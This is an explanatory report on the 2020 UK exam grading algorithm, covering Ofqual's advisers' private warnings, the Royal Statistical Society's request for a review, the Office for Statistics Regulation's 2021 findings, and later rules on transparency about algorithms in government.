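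Ofqual's reasons justify withholding the formula but not the trade-offs. No school could have calculated its 2020 grades from a table showing how eleven models performed on 2019 data. A school that had already submitted its grades could not have gained anything from learning that up to half of them might change. Ofqual had also been willing to help schools anticipate the model before they submitted their grades. In May it announced that it would use three years of A-level results, partly so that schools could base their proposals on those results.

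The RSS acknowledged that a public debate in June or July might not have produced agreement. But the debate would have been about a general method, before any student knew whether they stood to gain or lose, and it would have given Ofqual an early sign of how people would react. Taylor himself wrote on 25 June that it was important to settle the argument about moderation before results day.

### What the advisers said in private

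The inquiry evidence shows that Ofqual's advisers raised several of the problems that later became public. Leunig wrote on 5 April that teachers' grades would be too optimistic. He suggested collecting only rankings, with ties allowed where teachers could not separate two students, and adjusting the rankings statistically for unconscious bias. Ofqual objected to changing the rankings. In late June he warned that the model would lower many students' grades and cause widespread disappointment, and that it might favour grammar and private schools. Meadows replied that the advisers could discuss this at their next meeting.

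He and Taylor also discussed whether the unreliability of teachers' grades cast doubt on their rankings. Taylor nevertheless recorded in a note of the conversation that strict adjustment was probably necessary.

Cresswell, who chaired the advisers, wanted Ofqual to be open about the margin of error. In an email exchange about small schools, he wrote that "what we are doing is approximate" and suggested telling people that the grades were "effectively accurate to +/- one grade". If universities had known this, they would have had good reason to be more flexible with applicants who needed an A and received a B. Ofqual did publish its one-grade accuracy figures on results day, in a report of more than 300 pages, but students still received a single grade with no margin of error.

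Collier planned to show Gavin Williamson an overview of the early results when they met on 9 July. Taylor reported afterwards that Williamson supported the approach and understood that it would be hard to explain. On 12 August, the day before A-level results came out, Williamson still called calculated grades "the fairest method" without exams, while pressing Ofqual to allow appeals based on mocks.

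On 30 July, six days after the deadline for changing the model, Taylor asked whether it had a "flattening effect" on high achievers in low-performing schools. Meadows acknowledged that Ofqual had not analysed this. The exam boards estimated that unusual students might receive between a few hundred and a few thousand badly wrong grades, out of about six million entries. In early August, Ofqual's board reluctantly concluded that it had no valid way to correct these grades before results day, and left them to the appeals process.

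The RSS's Fellows would probably not have loosened the limit on grade inflation if they had joined the group, since ministers, the board and most of the advisers supported it. Leunig's warnings did not change the model, even though he sat in the group and had a senior job in government. The Fellows would also have had little time to influence the choice of approach, because Ofqual published its preference for a statistical one six days after the RSS's offer.

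Advisers who joined by the 1 May meeting might have had more success with the testing. The RSS had been asking about rankings and individual students' records since April, months before Taylor asked about high achievers. The advisers could have pressed Ofqual to repeat the 2019 test with imperfect rankings, and the board would then have had a more realistic error rate when it chose the model on 3 June.

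## The 2021 review and the lessons for algorithms in government

On 6 August 2020, a week before A-level results day, the Royal Statistical Society (RSS) published a statement by its education group and noted that the group was calling on the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) to examine the grading models. The OSR reported nearly seven months later, and the RSS said the report vindicated its views.

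### What the RSS asked for

The Office for Statistics Regulation (2020) first set out its position on 12 August, after receiving enquiries. It said that it did not regulate how public bodies use models in their operations and would not normally review a model's effect on individual results. But it expected the exam regulators to follow the principles of the Code of Practice for Statistics, the rulebook for official statistics.

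The OSR had supported Ofqual and its counterparts in not publishing their models until results day. It shared Ofqual's worry that earlier publication could influence schools' grades, and also feared that outsiders would rebuild the models and produce conflicting results. It praised Ofqual for holding a consultation and setting up an advisory group.

Two days later Ashby and Witherspoon (2020) sent the RSS's formal request. They agreed that the OSR should leave individual grades alone, since appeals and university admissions would deal with them. They wanted "a measured review" of the statistical models in all four UK nations, and of the process that had led to them. They asked in particular whether the regulators had achieved trustworthiness and quality, two of the Code's three tests (the third is value).

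They listed the RSS's technical objections, such as the uncertainty in schools' rankings, under quality. They complained under trustworthiness that the regulators had not explained their options and trade-offs while there was still time to discuss them. They thought a review would be worthwhile even if exams were never cancelled again, because the same questions would come up wherever public bodies used algorithms.

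They also wrote that fairness is not a statistical concept and that reasonable people disagree about it, but that people should be able to judge whether a procedure is fair before they know whom it will help or harm. Publishing the method on results day, as the OSR had recommended, allowed experts to check it but was too late for people to judge its fairness in this way.

The OSR agreed to a review on 18 August, the day after Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. In *Ed Humpherson to RSS* (Humpherson, 2020), its director general for regulation promised to consider how far the regulators had complied with the Code's principles. He ruled out taking any view on the best way to award grades without exams, and hoped to publish in September. The RSS offered to help (Royal Statistical Society, *RSS secures review of exam grading algorithm*, 2020).

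### How the OSR carried out the review

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) published the report on 2 March 2021. Its running account of the work, *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020), shows that it postponed publication from September to the end of November and then to the new year, partly to give the exam regulators time to comment on the draft.

The review's purpose also changed. The RSS had asked whether the regulators met the Code's standards, and in August Humpherson promised to look at compliance. By 13 October, in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The exams algorithm story is about more than just exams* (2020), he wrote that the OSR did not intend "to apportion blame". The final report, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), used the Code as a framework for drawing lessons and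 advised others on how to meet it. It declined to pass "definitive judgments" on whether any regulator had done well or badly.

The OSR's team met the four regulators, read public documents and held seminars with organisations that work on modelling and artificial intelligence. It examined the process from the ministers' first directions to the planned appeals. The public documents did not include the internal emails that the Covid-19 Inquiry later released, such as the one containing Taylor's late question about high achievers in low-performing schools.

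Four people oversaw the team's technical work: Ian Diamond, the National Statistician; David Norgrove, chair of the UK Statistics Authority; and the statisticians David Hand and David Spiegelhalter, both former presidents of the RSS. They had plenty of statistical expertise, but each had close ties to either the OSR's parent body or the society that had requested the review.

The OSR's review excluded individual results, the policy decisions behind the models, and compliance with laws outside its remit. Its executive summary does not mention the RSS, the two Fellows or the confidentiality agreement, although Ashby and Witherspoon had described the offer and the agreement at length. It recommends wider expert challenge but does not discuss why Ofqual and the RSS had failed to agree on terms for it.

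### What the OSR found

The four UK nations used different models, and all later reissued grades based on what schools had submitted. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that any model would have struggled to win public confidence. The regulators had little time, limited data and no earlier version to learn from, and they were told to maintain standards without disadvantaging any group. The Office also found that the regulators' staff had acted with honesty and integrity.

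The review's main criticism was that the regulators were very confident that a model could predict a single grade for each student in each subject while also meeting those national aims. They did not fully communicate the model's limitations or the uncertainty in its results. More public discussion of both, and of how appeals would deal with them, might have helped.

The OSR also criticised how the regulators checked the results. They had mostly analysed totals, with little human review of individual students' grades before results day, and had relied on appeals to catch mistakes. The OSR thought the regulators could have foreseen complaints about grades far from teachers' predictions and should have looked into such cases beforehand. They had made the same mistake in their public engagement, mostly testing reactions to how grades would be calculated rather than to the effects on individuals.

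The OSR was less critical on equality. The regulators had checked whether gaps between groups of students had widened and found that they had not. The OSR therefore called the belief that the models disadvantaged poorer students a "perception", though one that did much to cause the public anger. But a model can leave average gaps unchanged and still give unusually able students at schools with poor past results grades that are too low. Ofqual had not analysed this effect.

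The OSR also thought that few people understand how much statistics helps examiners set grade boundaries in an ordinary year. Many may therefore have assumed in 2020 that a machine had taken over from people.

These findings explain why the public lost confidence in the models more than they show whether the models deserved that confidence. Huy Duong, who had used data from an Oxford school to warn that Ofqual's plans had "virtually no chance" of both treating individuals fairly and controlling grade inflation, objected to this emphasis. In a comment on the Schools Week report *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash* (Whittaker, 2021), he wrote that the public had been right to distrust the grades because Ofqual had gone beyond what was statistically valid. Better communication could not have solved that problem, although an honest account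 of the uncertainty might have exposed it earlier.

### Recommendations

In *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation drew 40 lessons for people who build models. It grouped them under three principles: be open and trustworthy, be rigorous and ensure quality, and meet the need and provide public value. It also advised the policymakers who commission models to learn what assumptions the models rest on, and to consider whether they need a model at all.

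Its five formal recommendations were all about central government:

- The heads of the government's analysis and digital professions should lead jointly on models.
- Their staff should compile a directory of guidance, with help from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body.
- The same organisations should write guidance on testing whether the public will accept a model.
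- Everyone should know who commissioned a model, typically a minister, and who built it.
- Government bodies developing advanced models of high public value should consult the National Statistician.

The recommendation on accountability would have helped MPs who wanted to know who had set the limit on grade inflation. The last recommendation would only partly meet the RSS's wishes. The National Statistician can provide expertise but works for the state, and the RSS had wanted more experts who did not work for the state.

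### Whether the review vindicated the RSS

The Royal Statistical Society said in *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models* (2021) that the review supported the society's views that the regulators could have considered other approaches and that challenge from a wider range of statisticians might have helped. Witherspoon added that the OSR had acknowledged a role for statistics in deciding which schools' grades to query. The table compares these claims, and one from the August letter, with the review's executive summary.

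| RSS's claim | What the OSR wrote in the summary | Support |
|---|---|---|
| More outside statisticians might have helped | There was "limited professional statistical consensus", and more technical challenge might have increased it | Strong |
| Regulators could have considered other approaches | They could have made different choices "in some areas" | Partial |
| Statistics could have shown which schools' grades to query | No mention | None |
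| Regulators should have published their options before results day | They did not publish full details in advance, for several reasons | Weak |

The RSS's argument about outside experts was its strongest, though the OSR acknowledged that time was short. Its argument about alternatives was weaker, since the OSR had said from the start that it would not judge the best way to award grades. In the same response, the RSS complained more convincingly that the public had never openly discussed whether to adjust every school's grades or query only the unusual ones. Ofqual's advisers had discussed that choice in private, and its April consultation had covered only the general principle.

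The OSR had supported the decision to withhold the models, which it was now reviewing. In its summary, it gives the regulators' reasons for waiting, including a wish not to make students anxious, but does not say whether they could have released the options and trade-offs once schools had submitted their grades. The summary also leaves out the OSR's earlier support for the decision.

The RSS and the OSR also treated the limit on grade inflation differently. The RSS now said plainly that the ceiling had been "too low". In its summary, the OSR listed the need to maintain standards among the constraints that made the task difficult. Statistics alone can't settle that disagreement, because it depends on how much inflation is worth accepting to spare individual students.

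The RSS said that the OSR's report "was never meant to have been a technical review", and that researchers might be able to carry one out if Ofqual released the data. It thought the Education Committee was the right body to pursue political accountability. The RSS's August letter, in which Ashby and Witherspoon asked whether the models achieved quality, had suggested a more ambitious review. In its summary, the OSR took no position on whether the rankings were too uncertain, or schools' results too variable, for Ofqual to rely on them as heavily as it did.

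### The promise of no algorithms

Ministers had turned against grading by algorithm by the time the review appeared. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had blamed a "mutant algorithm" for the 2020 grades, as Whittaker recalled, and Sally Collier had resigned as Ofqual's chief regulator. With exams cancelled for a second year, Gavin Williamson told MPs in January 2021 that the government would "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

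The OSR feared that other public bodies would also give up useful models to avoid a backlash. Humpherson had warned of a "chilling effect" in October, and the review opened with the same concern. The only example in its executive summary was the 2021 exam plans, including Williamson's promise. These showed that ministers did not want to repeat a particular failure, but were weak evidence of a wider retreat. In its press release, *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* (2021), the OSR went slightly further and expressed concern that public bodies "are now less willing" to use models, whereas the review had described this as a future risk.

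Witherspoon thought Williamson's promise "risks missing the point". She said algorithms had a role but had to be fit for purpose. The Royal Statistical Society worried that the government had gone from relying too heavily on a model to letting schools do much as they liked. It wanted schools to use their past results as a guide, and exam boards to use them to check for unusual grades before results day. The society warned in *RSS calls for more clarity on 2021 exam grade plans* (2021) that the plans put quality control at risk.

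### What the RSS wanted government to learn

Together, the RSS's letters and its response to the review contain four demands that apply well beyond exams. Public bodies should publish the options, evidence and trade-offs before anyone knows who will win or lose. They should separate technical questions from value judgements, and involve the public in the latter. They should bring in independent experts early, on terms that let them discuss the choices afterwards. They should also be open about uncertainty.

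The RSS made some of the same demands about the pandemic as a whole. In a December 2020 submission to MPs, it argued that more statistical expertise in decisions could have improved policy, and that government needed to be clear and transparent about data. It also thought ministers could have used epidemic models in a way that did more for public confidence. The demand about confidentiality terms was more specific to its dispute with Ofqual.

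### What has changed since

The OSR turned its lessons into guidance. According to the Government Actuary's Department's *A new model for modelling* (2021), it consulted analysts, data scientists and senior officials from across government. It published a first version in October 2021. It also tried out the lessons on QCovid, a calculator that estimates a person's risk from Covid-19, as Mulligan describes in *QCovid® case study*. The final version, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Guidance for Models* (2022), came out that August.

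The guidance includes questions for developers, such as whether their model is clear and accessible and how they will measure its performance. Its ethical principles include transparency and attention to the public's views. *A model's journey to Trustworthiness, Quality and Value*, from the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), says that the OSR included all the lessons from the exam review and loosened the link to the Code of Practice because analysts and data scientists thought the messages were stronger without it. That may make the guidance more appealing to people who do not produce official statistics. But the RSS had based its request for a review on the regulators' duty to follow the Code, and advice that is separate from the Code gives critics less basis for holding a public body to account.

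The government's main transparency measure is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which it launched in November 2021. Public bodies use it to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with people directly. The record covers how the tool works, what alternatives the organisation considered, and how people can appeal. In February 2024 the government announced that the standard would be compulsory for central departments, but they were slow to comply. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had been published by January 2025.

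The standard partly meets the RSS's first demand, since a list of alternatives is more than Ofqual gave the public before results day in 2020. However, the records cover tools that organisations are already piloting or using, so a department could publish a complete record without having held the early debate that Ashby and Witherspoon wanted. Describing a tool also does not by itself separate the technical choices from the political ones.

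There has been more progress on uncertainty and openness about evidence. In October 2025 the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR, 2025) issued guidance that makes openness the default whenever public bodies use statistics, data or other analysis in public. The OSR has also shown that it will challenge powerful institutions, including the Covid-19 Inquiry, whose evidence revealed much about Ofqual's model. The Inquiry had written in an executive summary that modelling "established" that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the OSR objected that this wording overstated the certainty of the figure.

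The inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), accepted in February that the summary had not sufficiently expressed the uncertainty, and said that the inquiry had tightened its checks on later summaries. The OSR achieved this by letter after publication, and the figure was not used to decide anything about an individual. If a model were used to set grades or benefits, a correction at that stage would come after people had received their results.

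The RSS has made the least progress on its demand about experts. The OSR's principles call for a full range of experts, but neither the principles nor the OSR's five recommendations address what those experts may say afterwards. A department could follow all five recommendations and still ask an outside statistician to sign the confidentiality agreement that Ofqual drew up in March 2020.
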